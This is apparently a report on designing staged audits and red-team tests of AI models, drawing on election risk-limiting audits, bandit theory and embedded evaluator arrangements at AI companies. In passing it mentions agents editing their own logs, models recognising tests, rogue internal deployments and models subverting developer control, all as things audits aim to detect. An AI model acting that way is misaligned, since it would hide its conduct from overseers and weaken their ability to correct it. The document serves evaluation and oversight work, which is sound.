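Suppose a human verdict costs 100 times as much as generating and scoring an output. The judge gives 2% of outputs a high score, 8% a medium score and 90% a low score, and the rates of real failures in these groups are 50%, 10% and 0.5%. The threshold is a one-third chance of failure, so reviewers should read only the high-scoring outputs. Finding a failure then takes an average of 100 outputs and two human verdicts, which together cost as much as 300 outputs. If people read every output, the figure would be about 4,500. If a human verdict cost only five times as much as an output, the threshold would fall to 6%, and reviewers should read the medium-scoring outputs too.

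Testers rarely know these probabilities, so Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require them. It starts by generating a few outputs and checking a few of the highest-scoring ones, then increases both numbers until a check succeeds. They tested it on 27 mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, with each check costing ten times as much as each output. The cheapest fixed plan that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as their method on the mathematics problems and 5.5 times as much on the programming problems. At the same average cost as their method, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

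All of these problems had at least one correct solution among the samples, but a target model may have none of the failures the tester is looking for. The method would then never stop, so the tester has to set a maximum. It also stops after one success, while most testers want to find several different failures. The study leaves parallel checking to future work.

The guarantee for this method depends on a higher score never meaning a lower chance that reviewers will confirm a failure. If the judge gives low scores to a subtle kind of failure, reviewers working from the top of the list will reach those outputs last. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without some link between scores and outcomes, no method can avoid large losses in the worst case. When a check costs 100 times as much as an output, the cost can be at least 25 times what it would be for someone who knew where the failures were.

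## Audits carried out in stages

Under the double sampling plan for agent records, reviewers read a first batch and then accept the pile, reject it or keep reading. In a staged audit, the auditors can also change what they test.

In each stage, auditors run a batch of tests, then decide whether to stop, widen or redirect the audit and record their reasons. Suppose an agent fails three of 200 randomly drawn tasks, and in all three it edited its own logs. The auditors can stop if one such failure is enough to block the release. They can also widen the audit with 400 more random tasks to measure the failure rate better, or redirect it to 150 tasks involving logs.

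Auditors should write down their reasons for the next batch before sending it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether they planned the extension or added it because they disliked the first results.

### Risk-limiting election audits

The best-developed theory of staged auditing comes from elections. In many US states, officials have checked machine counts by drawing paper ballots at random and reading them by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit α is the highest permitted chance that the audit confirms a wrong result. With a risk limit of 10%, if the reported winner lost, the audit has at least a 90% chance of not confirming the result.

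The most popular rule for these audits comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates's *BRAVO*. It is Wald's sequential test applied to ballots. It compares the reported result with a tie, since a tie is the wrong result that is hardest to distinguish from a real win. If the winner's reported share is p, and k of the n ballots drawn so far are for the winner, the officials calculate

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (1/2)ⁿ

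and stop when this ratio reaches 1/α. If the reported share is 75%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each ballot for the loser halves it. With a risk limit of 10%, the ratio has to reach 10, so six ballots in a row for the winner are enough.

BRAVO needs the fewest ballots on average if officials check the ratio after every ballot and the reported tally is correct. But officials usually draw hundreds or thousands of ballots before checking. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives an example with the same 75% share and 10% limit, in which officials apply BRAVO only at the end of a round of 50 ballots. They can stop if at least 34 are for the winner. With 33, the ratio is 4.9 and they have to draw more, even if the first six ballots were all for the winner, which would have ended a ballot-by-ballot audit.

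The rule is much stricter than it needs to be, so officials check more ballots than necessary. In a tied election, a sample of 50 ballots would include 34 or more for the reported winner only 0.8% of the time, but the officials were willing to accept a 10% risk.

They can recover some of the loss by recording the order in which they drew the ballots and checking whether the ratio reached 10 at any point. *Minerva* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that needs no record of the order and does better in large rounds. It compares the chance of drawing k or more ballots for the winner if the reported result is right with the same chance if the election was tied. In the 50-ballot example, 31 ballots for the winner are enough, because the chance of drawing at least that many is 98.6% under the reported result and 5.9% in a tie, a ratio of nearly 17. If the reported result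 is right, the audit ends in the first round 98.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% under BRAVO's end-of-round rule.

The rule also works over several rounds. In each round, the chance of confirming a tied election is at most α times the chance of stopping in that round if the reported result is right. These stopping chances add up to at most 1 across all rounds, so the total risk is at most α.

Zagórski and colleagues calculated how many ballots Michigan would have needed after the 2020 presidential election for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, with a 10% risk limit. BRAVO needed 18,161 when officials checked only at the end of the round and 12,293 when they kept the ballots in order. Minerva needed 8,807. With a check after every ballot, BRAVO would need a little under 6,000 on average, according to a standard approximation. So a stopping rule designed for single ballots caused most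 of the apparent increase in ballots from using one large round, much as poor batch selection caused a large part of the loss in the drug search.

### Letting results set the size of the next round

Minerva, like the group-sequential designs used in clinical trials, requires the round sizes to be fixed in advance. This is because Zagórski and colleagues proved Minerva's risk limit only for that case. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) removes the restriction. Its rule multiplies BRAVO's ratio for the ballots already drawn by Minerva's ratio for the new round, and officials stop when the product reaches 1/α. Broadrick and colleagues prove that the risk limit holds even if someone chooses each round size after seeing the earlier results.

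In one example, officials auditing a close race draw 17,272 ballots and can finish the audit if at least 8,725 are for the winner. If they find 8,724, a standard Minerva schedule still raises the total drawn to 43,180. With Providence, they can draw a total of 34,078 and have a 90% chance of finishing in the second round. If only 8,637 of the first 17,272 ballots are for the winner, the same Minerva schedule has a 73% chance of finishing in the second round. Providence raises the total to 58,007 to keep the chance at 90%.

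The same rule works for a safety test. In the earlier case, a 1% failure rate is acceptable and a 5% rate isn't. A tester who allows a 5% chance of passing a model with a 5% failure rate starts with 75 queries and passes the model if it never fails. After one failure, the tester could send another 61 queries and pass the model if at most one of them fails. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this second round 88% of the time. After two failures, the tester could send another 134 queries and pass the model if at most two of them fail, which would pass the same model 85% of the time. The two-round plan described earlier used another 117 queries in both cases.

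Election auditors have two advantages over AI auditors, whichever statistical formula each uses. The ballots stay the same between rounds if officials keep them secure. When the evidence remains weak, officials can always draw more ballots, up to a full hand count. An AI auditor can't test every possible query, and may lose access to the model before reaching a conclusion.

### Access before release

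Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before release. If each round takes five days, the access periods of about four weeks described earlier allow at most five or six rounds. The actual number is usually unclear because evaluators tend to publish the dates and duration of their testing but not the number of rounds.

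Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo argues that such testing couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Late testing also makes a second stage less useful, because the developer has little time to fix a problem and have the new version tested.

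Evaluators return to the same companies. The evaluations that METR lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include three done with OpenAI between August 2025 and June 2026, on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use what it learned from each test to design the next, but couldn't treat the three as stages of one audit because each was of a new model.

### Periodic audits

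Another approach is to audit the company at regular intervals. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said it would assess each company's overall risk of losing control of its AI systems, instead of focusing on single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (agents running without authorization) but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and now lists one dated August to October.

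Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor who found a weakness and came back for the next stage a year later would probably be testing a different model. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By 22 September, METR had published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

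Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as whether a company monitors all its internal agents and who can halt a training run. An auditor could find a gap in the monitoring one year and check the next year whether the company had closed it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

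By mid-October, six METR staff had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. The terms vary between evaluators:

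- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, divides the work into two stages covering four claims, including that training didn't encourage subversion and that strong tests don't elicit it.
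- METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run and the agreed access, it can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.
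- Goodfire is analyzing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that each round takes five days.

| Arrangement | Time available | Rounds possible | Opportunity to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | About four weeks | 5 or 6 | Usually with the next model |
| Annual audit | Varies | Varies | After a year |
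| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | 8 | Follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | About 24 | Second stage within the same pilot |

Embedded evaluators thus have more time for follow-up, but the company can still limit it. Transluce may ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. At Anthropic, the biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and the company will consider giving it wider access afterwards. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to be invited back twice after their first visit. In all these AI audits, the company has a say in whether the next stage happens and how wide it is, whereas in an election audit weak evidence automatically means that more ballots are checked.

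In early December, this became a public dispute. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research wrote that OpenAI had reduced the whole evaluation to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo Research could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive the terms are in practice. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicts that Apollo Research will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

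"Undetermined" is a legitimate result for an audit carried out in stages. Election auditors report it until they have enough evidence, and an AI auditor who can't run the next stage should do the same. If the company or a regulator then treats the absence of a finding as a pass, a developer could benefit from restricting the audit.

### A different model at the next stage

AI companies often change a model between stages for good reasons. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). By the time a finding is published, the company may have already replaced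 the version it describes.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview twice on a simulated cyber-attack with 32 steps. In the first test, the model completed the attack in three of ten runs. In the second, a newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten.

The success rate doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If both checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test). The results don't show that the checkpoints are equally capable either, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 30% to 60%, the institute would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint.

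Combining the two tests wouldn't help. The combined rate of 45%, from nine successes in 20 runs, would be an average of the two checkpoints' success rates, weighted by how often the institute happened to run each one.

The institute doesn't need to compare the checkpoints if it only wants to know whether each one can complete the attack, since the first test showed this for the older checkpoint and the second for the newer one. To find out whether the newer checkpoint is more dangerous, it should run both in the same stage, with the same tools and limits, because the test itself may have changed between stages.

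METR's terms at OpenAI let it sample checkpoints from the training run, so it could find a problem in a late checkpoint and then test earlier ones to see when the problem first appeared. Someone who can test only the current version through a public interface can't do this.

### Results to keep and results to repeat

Auditors can combine random samples from different stages if the model, its safeguards and the test setup haven't changed, and if the stopping rule accounts for repeated looks at the data. If the model has changed, the auditor has to start counting again. Suppose a model gives 200 safe answers, the developer updates it, and the new version gives 100 more. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 3%, not the 1% you would get by counting all 300 answers.

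For a release decision, it is safer to rely on the new answers alone. An auditor might give the old answers partial weight on the grounds that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged. Counting each of the 200 old answers as a fifth of an answer would lower the bound to about 2.1%. But the auditor could justify that weight from the new version's data only with enough new answers to make the old ones largely unnecessary.

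The auditor can still use much of the other work, including the queries, the rubric and any ideas about where the model is weak. Old failures remain valid findings about the old version and can go into a regression set. Evidence about the company may also remain valid. When METR revised its review of Anthropic's report, it reused a less redacted version of the report, a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It also promised another update if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions.

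These results have to be repeated on the new version:

- The failure rate and its upper bound, using a new random sample.
- Every pass that the release decision depends on, including passes in areas the developer didn't mean to change, since a fix for one weakness can create another.
- Tests of any filter or monitor that has changed, and of unchanged ones if the new model might get around them.
- A check of the judge against a few human verdicts, because the new version may fail in ways the judge hasn't seen.

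Sending the same queries again may not show whether a newer model is safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. If the model fails less often on the old queries, it could be safer, or it could have learned to recognize the test. The auditor can add newly written queries and check whether the failure rate falls on both the old and the new ones.

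This repetition uses up the access period. Suppose an auditor has 30 days for six rounds of 300 queries, and the developer supplies a new checkpoint after the fourth round. Only 600 of the 1,800 queries then test the version the public will use. Even if the model passes all 600, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.5%, compared with 0.17% if the model had stayed the same. The developer can avoid this by delivering fixes earlier or by extending the access period whenever the model changes.

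## Choosing the number and size of rounds

An auditor who has time for six rounds doesn't have to use all six. Every round has a cost of its own, however few queries it contains, because someone has to read the results and plan the next batch while the rest of the test waits. A simple model of the total is

total cost = queries × price per query + rounds × cost of a round

### Prices and the best number of rounds

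Suppose we are searching for a boundary among 1,000 positions on the severity scale. Each query costs $50 (roughly half an hour of a reviewer's time), and each round adds $1,000. With rounds of equal size, the query counts worked out earlier give these total costs.

| Rounds | Queries | Cost of queries | Cost of rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | $49,950 | $1,000 | $50,950 |
| 2 | 62 | $3,100 | $2,000 | $5,100 |
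| 3 | 27 | $1,350 | $3,000 | $4,350 |
| 4 | 20 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | 15 | $750 | $5,000 | $5,750 |
| 10 | 10 | $500 | $10,000 | $10,500 |

Three rounds are cheapest. Two or four would cost a few hundred dollars more, but a single batch would cost over eleven times as much as three rounds.

The best number of rounds depends only on the ratio between the two prices.

| Cost of a round ÷ price of a query | Best number of rounds |
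|---|---|
| Over 937 | 1 |
| 35 to 937 | 2 |
| 7 to 35 | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Under 1 | 10 |

If a program judges single prompts at $1 each and a round still costs $1,000, one batch is cheapest at $1,999, but two rounds cost only $63 more. If each query is a long agent task that costs $500 to run and read, five rounds are cheapest. A tester who can only guess the prices should plan for two or three rounds, because this adds little cost if one batch would have been cheapest.

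Sometimes a limit on batch size determines how many rounds are needed. Li and colleagues show that if a round can hold at most B queries, problems like this one need on the order of log E / log(B + 1) rounds, where E is the number of relevant queries. At 20 queries a night, the severity search takes three nights, because the range shrinks from 1,000 positions to 48, then to 3, then to 1.

More rounds don't always reduce the number of queries. In the other problem that Li and colleagues study, the answers to a few queries identify the only other query that matters, so two rounds save as many queries as fully sequential testing. With 1,000 relevant queries, a one-batch tester has to send all of them, while a two-round tester sends 13 and then one more. A fully sequential tester also needs 14.

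A search for failures has no fixed end point, so the tester can compare the cost of another round with the cost of finding the same failures by sending more queries in one batch. In the 20-category test, splitting 200 queries into two rounds adds about 19 failures for $1,000. Finding that many extra failures in one batch would take about 770 more queries, which would cost $38,600. If the model fails 11% of the time in its weakest category and 2% in the others, the second round adds only 1.8 failures, but finding those in one batch would still cost about $3,700.

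### When results can only lower the value of later queries

Several theorems say how few rounds can match, or nearly match, a fully sequential test. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, study a tester who picks k of n possible queries and gets a score that depends on the results, such as the number of distinct weaknesses found. The tester knows the probability of every possible set of results in advance. The score must also meet two conditions:

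- No query has a negative expected gain, whatever the results so far (adaptive monotonicity).
- The expected gain from a query never rises as more results come in (adaptive submodularity).

A tester who sends one query at a time, always choosing the one with the highest expected gain, then gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected score. Esfandiari and colleagues come within any chosen ε of this guarantee using on the order of log n × log k rounds. If the number of rounds grows more slowly than log n, no plan can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score.

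They prove this lower limit with an example that translates easily to safety testing. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses. One affects a single prompt, the next affects two, the next four, and so on up to 512, for 1,023 prompts in all. Each result reveals every other prompt with the same weakness, so a sequential tester can avoid repeats and find all ten weaknesses with ten queries. A tester who sends ten queries in one batch finds about 3.7 on average, because three-quarters of the prompts belong to the two most common weaknesses.

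The same example shows that batches of a fixed size r can lose a factor of order r/log² r. Ignoring constants, that is about 5 for batches of 100 and 21 for batches of 1,000. Esfandiari and colleagues avoid the loss by letting batch sizes vary with the results.

The theorem doesn't give a usable number of rounds. For 500 queries from a pool of 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 54,000 rounds, although 500 rounds would already be fully sequential. A search for failures also tends to violate the second condition. In the 20-category test, a failure makes another query in the same category more likely to find one. The condition is more likely to hold when the tester counts distinct weaknesses and can recognize repeats.

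### Batched bandits

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time. In safety testing, the options could be risk categories and the payoff could be finding a failure. Regret would then be the expected number of failures missed by not sending every query to the category where the model fails most often.

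Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. With two treatments, T patients and M batches, they found that the worst-case regret is of order

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

ignoring logarithmic factors. For T = 10,000, this gives:

| Batches | Order of worst-case regret |
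|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 116 |
| Fully sequential | 100 |

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended this to any number of options and proved that, for T queries, on the order of log log T batches are necessary and sufficient to match the fully sequential rate. With base-2 logarithms, log log T rises only from 3.7 for 10,000 queries to 4.3 for a million.

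One method splits each batch except the last equally among the remaining categories, then drops those whose averages are clearly below the highest. It sends the entire last batch to the category with the highest average. For 10,000 queries in three batches, the method's formula gives batches of about 193, 2,490 and 7,317. The first batch is small because queries sent before any results come in are the most likely to be wasted.

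The worst case includes options that are almost tied. When the gaps between options are larger, a sequential tester can do much better, and a batched tester needs more rounds to keep up. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method for keeping up that uses on the order of log T rounds, where T is the number of queries. It also cites a proof by Gao and colleagues that at least order log T/log log T rounds are necessary. For 10,000 queries, these come to about nine and four rounds, ignoring constants.

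Gao and colleagues also considered testers who choose each batch size after seeing earlier results. This can reduce regret by at most a factor of order M², ignoring logarithmic factors, and it is not known whether it can help that much. For this kind of problem, a tester can therefore fix the schedule in advance and use the results only to choose where the queries go.

The constants are also a problem here. The proof assumes payoffs with a variance of 1, which is much higher than the variance of rare failures. With 20 categories and a budget of 10,000 queries, its rule would need about 1,740 queries per category to drop one whose failure rate was 29 percentage points below the leader's. That is about 35,000 queries in all, well over the budget.

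Safety testing also has a different goal from minimizing regret. Perchet and colleagues call exploration in the last batch pointless because its results can't guide later choices, but a safety tester can still report them. When regret is the measure, the thousandth copy of a failure counts as much as the first, but few testers would want to use 73% of their queries on one known weakness. These bandit models also assume a fixed list of options whose rewards don't change, while a tester may invent new kinds of query halfway through.

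### Parallel searches that share results

The tester can also divide the work among several searchers who each work sequentially and occasionally share results. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies k workers trying to identify the best option. If they never communicate, or only take a majority vote, they are no faster than one worker in the worst case. With a single exchange of results, they can be about √k times faster, and in general no method limited to one exchange does better.

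In one method, each worker gets a random subset of the options. The worker spends half its time finding the best option in its subset and the other half measuring that option, then reports the option's name and average. Among 100 workers, about ten or more are likely to name the true best option, which is enough for it to stand out when the workers pool their reports.

In *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019) found that when workers have a fixed amount of time, their speed-up over a single searcher grows with the number of exchanges between them. With K workers and R rounds, separated by R − 1 exchanges, the speed-up is about K^((R−1)/R), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table applies this formula to 100 workers. Its last column divides 100 by the speed-up to give the workers' total queries as a multiple of a single searcher's.

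| Exchanges | Speed-up | Total queries relative to one searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 63 | 1.6 |

Parallel searches save time but use more queries, and sharing results reduces the number of extra queries. Tao and colleagues describe the total cost as a weighted sum of rounds and time. But they measure time by the number of queries the busiest worker makes, so their total leaves out what the other workers' queries would cost at, for example, $50 each.

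They also show that workers who must reach a stated confidence can need more rounds than workers with a fixed amount of time, because the number of rounds needed to reach that confidence grows as the gap between the two best options shrinks. A tester with few rounds may do better to fix the test's duration and report the confidence reached.

The workers above need to agree because they are looking for one best option, but testers usually want to find many different failures. Testers can give each searcher a different category, so that even searchers who never communicate do useful work.

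### Practical designs

A common plan is to start with a broad batch and follow it with smaller directed ones, as in the two-round version of the 20-category test. The size of the first batch often matters little. With 200 queries, first batches of 40, 60, 80 and 100 give averages of 23.7, 25.6, 25.4 and 23.8 failures. But the first batch has to cover every category, so with 200 categories it would use up all the queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping a long list of categories into branches, so that the program picks a branch and then a category within it.

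They also recommend running many searches in parallel while running the queries within each search one at a time or in small batches. Their experiments didn't compare this with other arrangements, but the recommendation fits the theory of parallel exploration. The tester gives each search its own category, writer or starting case, and uses a model as the judge so that verdicts come back immediately. If each step takes ten minutes, 20 searches of 40 queries each complete 800 queries in under seven hours, and the last query in each search can draw on 39 earlier results. The tester then compares the findings, stops searches that have found the same weakness, and restarts them elsewhere. In Inspect, each search could be a separate task. Inspect runs one task at a time by default, so the tester would have to raise that limit, which UK AISI recommends when each task has few samples.

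The separate random sample described earlier can accompany any search and be run on the first day, because later results don't change which queries belong in it.

Batches can also grow as uncertainty falls. Esfandiari and colleagues have a rule for this, based on a ratio they call the information gap:

expected gain from the best next query without the pending results ÷ expected gain if the tester could see them first

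The tester keeps adding queries to the batch until this ratio falls below a chosen limit, then sends the batch. At the start of the 20-category test, every query has a 2.45% chance of failing. If the tester could see the result of one pending query before choosing the next, the next would have an average chance of 2.87%, so the ratio is 85%. With two pending queries in different categories, the ratio is 75%. A tester with a limit of 80% would therefore start with batches of two. Once the tester is almost certain which category is weak, pending results hardly affect the next choice, and the batches can be large. The guarantee behind the rule doesn't cover this test, but the ratio is still a sensible guide.

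Starting with small batches uses fewer queries but takes more rounds than starting with a broad batch. Starting broad is therefore usually better when each round has to wait for human reviewers. When a model judge gives immediate verdicts, the search can start with single queries and send larger batches later.

### A two-week plan

Suppose a tester has ten working days to test an agent in 20 risk categories. Each task takes ten minutes, and a model judge gives an immediate verdict. Four reviewers each read 12 records a day, which leaves them time to discuss the rubric. Over days 2 to 9, they can read 384 records.

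| Round | Tasks sent | Search and follow-up records read | Random-sample passes read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day 1) | 900: 500 random and 20 in each category | 60 on days 2–3 | 36 |
| 2 (night after day 3) | 400: ten searches of 40 | 60 on days 4–5 | 36 |
| 3 (night after day 5) | 200: five searches of 40 | 40 on days 6–7 | 56 |
| 4 (night after day 7) | 60: 20 new tasks for each of three weaknesses | 60 on days 8–9 | 22 |

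The plan uses 1,560 tasks and 370 human readings, which leaves room for 14 more. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends the first batch on day 1. With 32 tasks running at once, it takes about five hours. The reviewers start with everything the judge flagged in the random sample, then read flagged records from the categories.
2. Six of the ten searches in round 2 follow up the best leads, and the other four go to categories with no failures so far. Each starts with one task at a time. After three failures of the same kind, it sends variants in batches of five.
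3. After reading the results, the tester merges searches that found the same weakness and picks five leads for round 3, including at least one in a category that hasn't had a search.
4. In round 4, the tester writes new tasks for the three most serious weaknesses to see how often each one works. The reviewers read all 60 records.
5. Between rounds, the reviewers work through 150 randomly chosen records from the random sample that the judge passed as safe. These don't affect what the tester sends next, so they can fill any spare time.

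On day 10, the tester writes the report. If the reviewers confirm a failure serious enough to block the release, the tester can stop early.

Suppose it costs $2 to run and automatically judge a task, $50 for a person to read a record, and $1,000 for each round. The test then costs $25,620, of which human reading accounts for 72% and the four rounds for 16%. Dropping a round would save at most $1,000 plus the cost of its tasks and readings, so a tester who needs to cut the budget should first look for records that people don't have to read.

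The plan would probably detect any category that fails often. If a category fails 10% of the time, its 20 tasks in the first batch include at least one failure 88% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 18%, and the tester would have to rely on the random sample or one of the searches to find the problem.

The random sample can rule out a high failure rate in ordinary use. If neither the judge nor the reviewers find a failure, the 150 human readings put an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate among records the judge passed. The full 500 tasks would lower the bound on the overall failure rate to 0.6%, but only if the judge misses nothing and the reviewers recognize every failure they read. If the judge missed every failure in a model that fails on one task in 1,000, the reviewers would have only a 14% chance of seeing one.

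Round 4 gives a rough estimate of how often each weakness causes a failure. If 12 of 20 new tasks fail, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%. That result is enough to show that the first failure wasn't a fluke, but the interval is too wide to tell whether a later fix has reduced the rate from 60% to 40%.

Nobody can calculate in advance the chance that the searches will find a given weakness, because it depends on whether partial successes point towards that weakness. A weakness that appears in stages could emerge within 40 steps. If a trigger phrase has no effect until it is complete and affects one task in 100,000, 1,560 tasks would have about a 1.6% chance of including an affected one, and more rounds wouldn't help.
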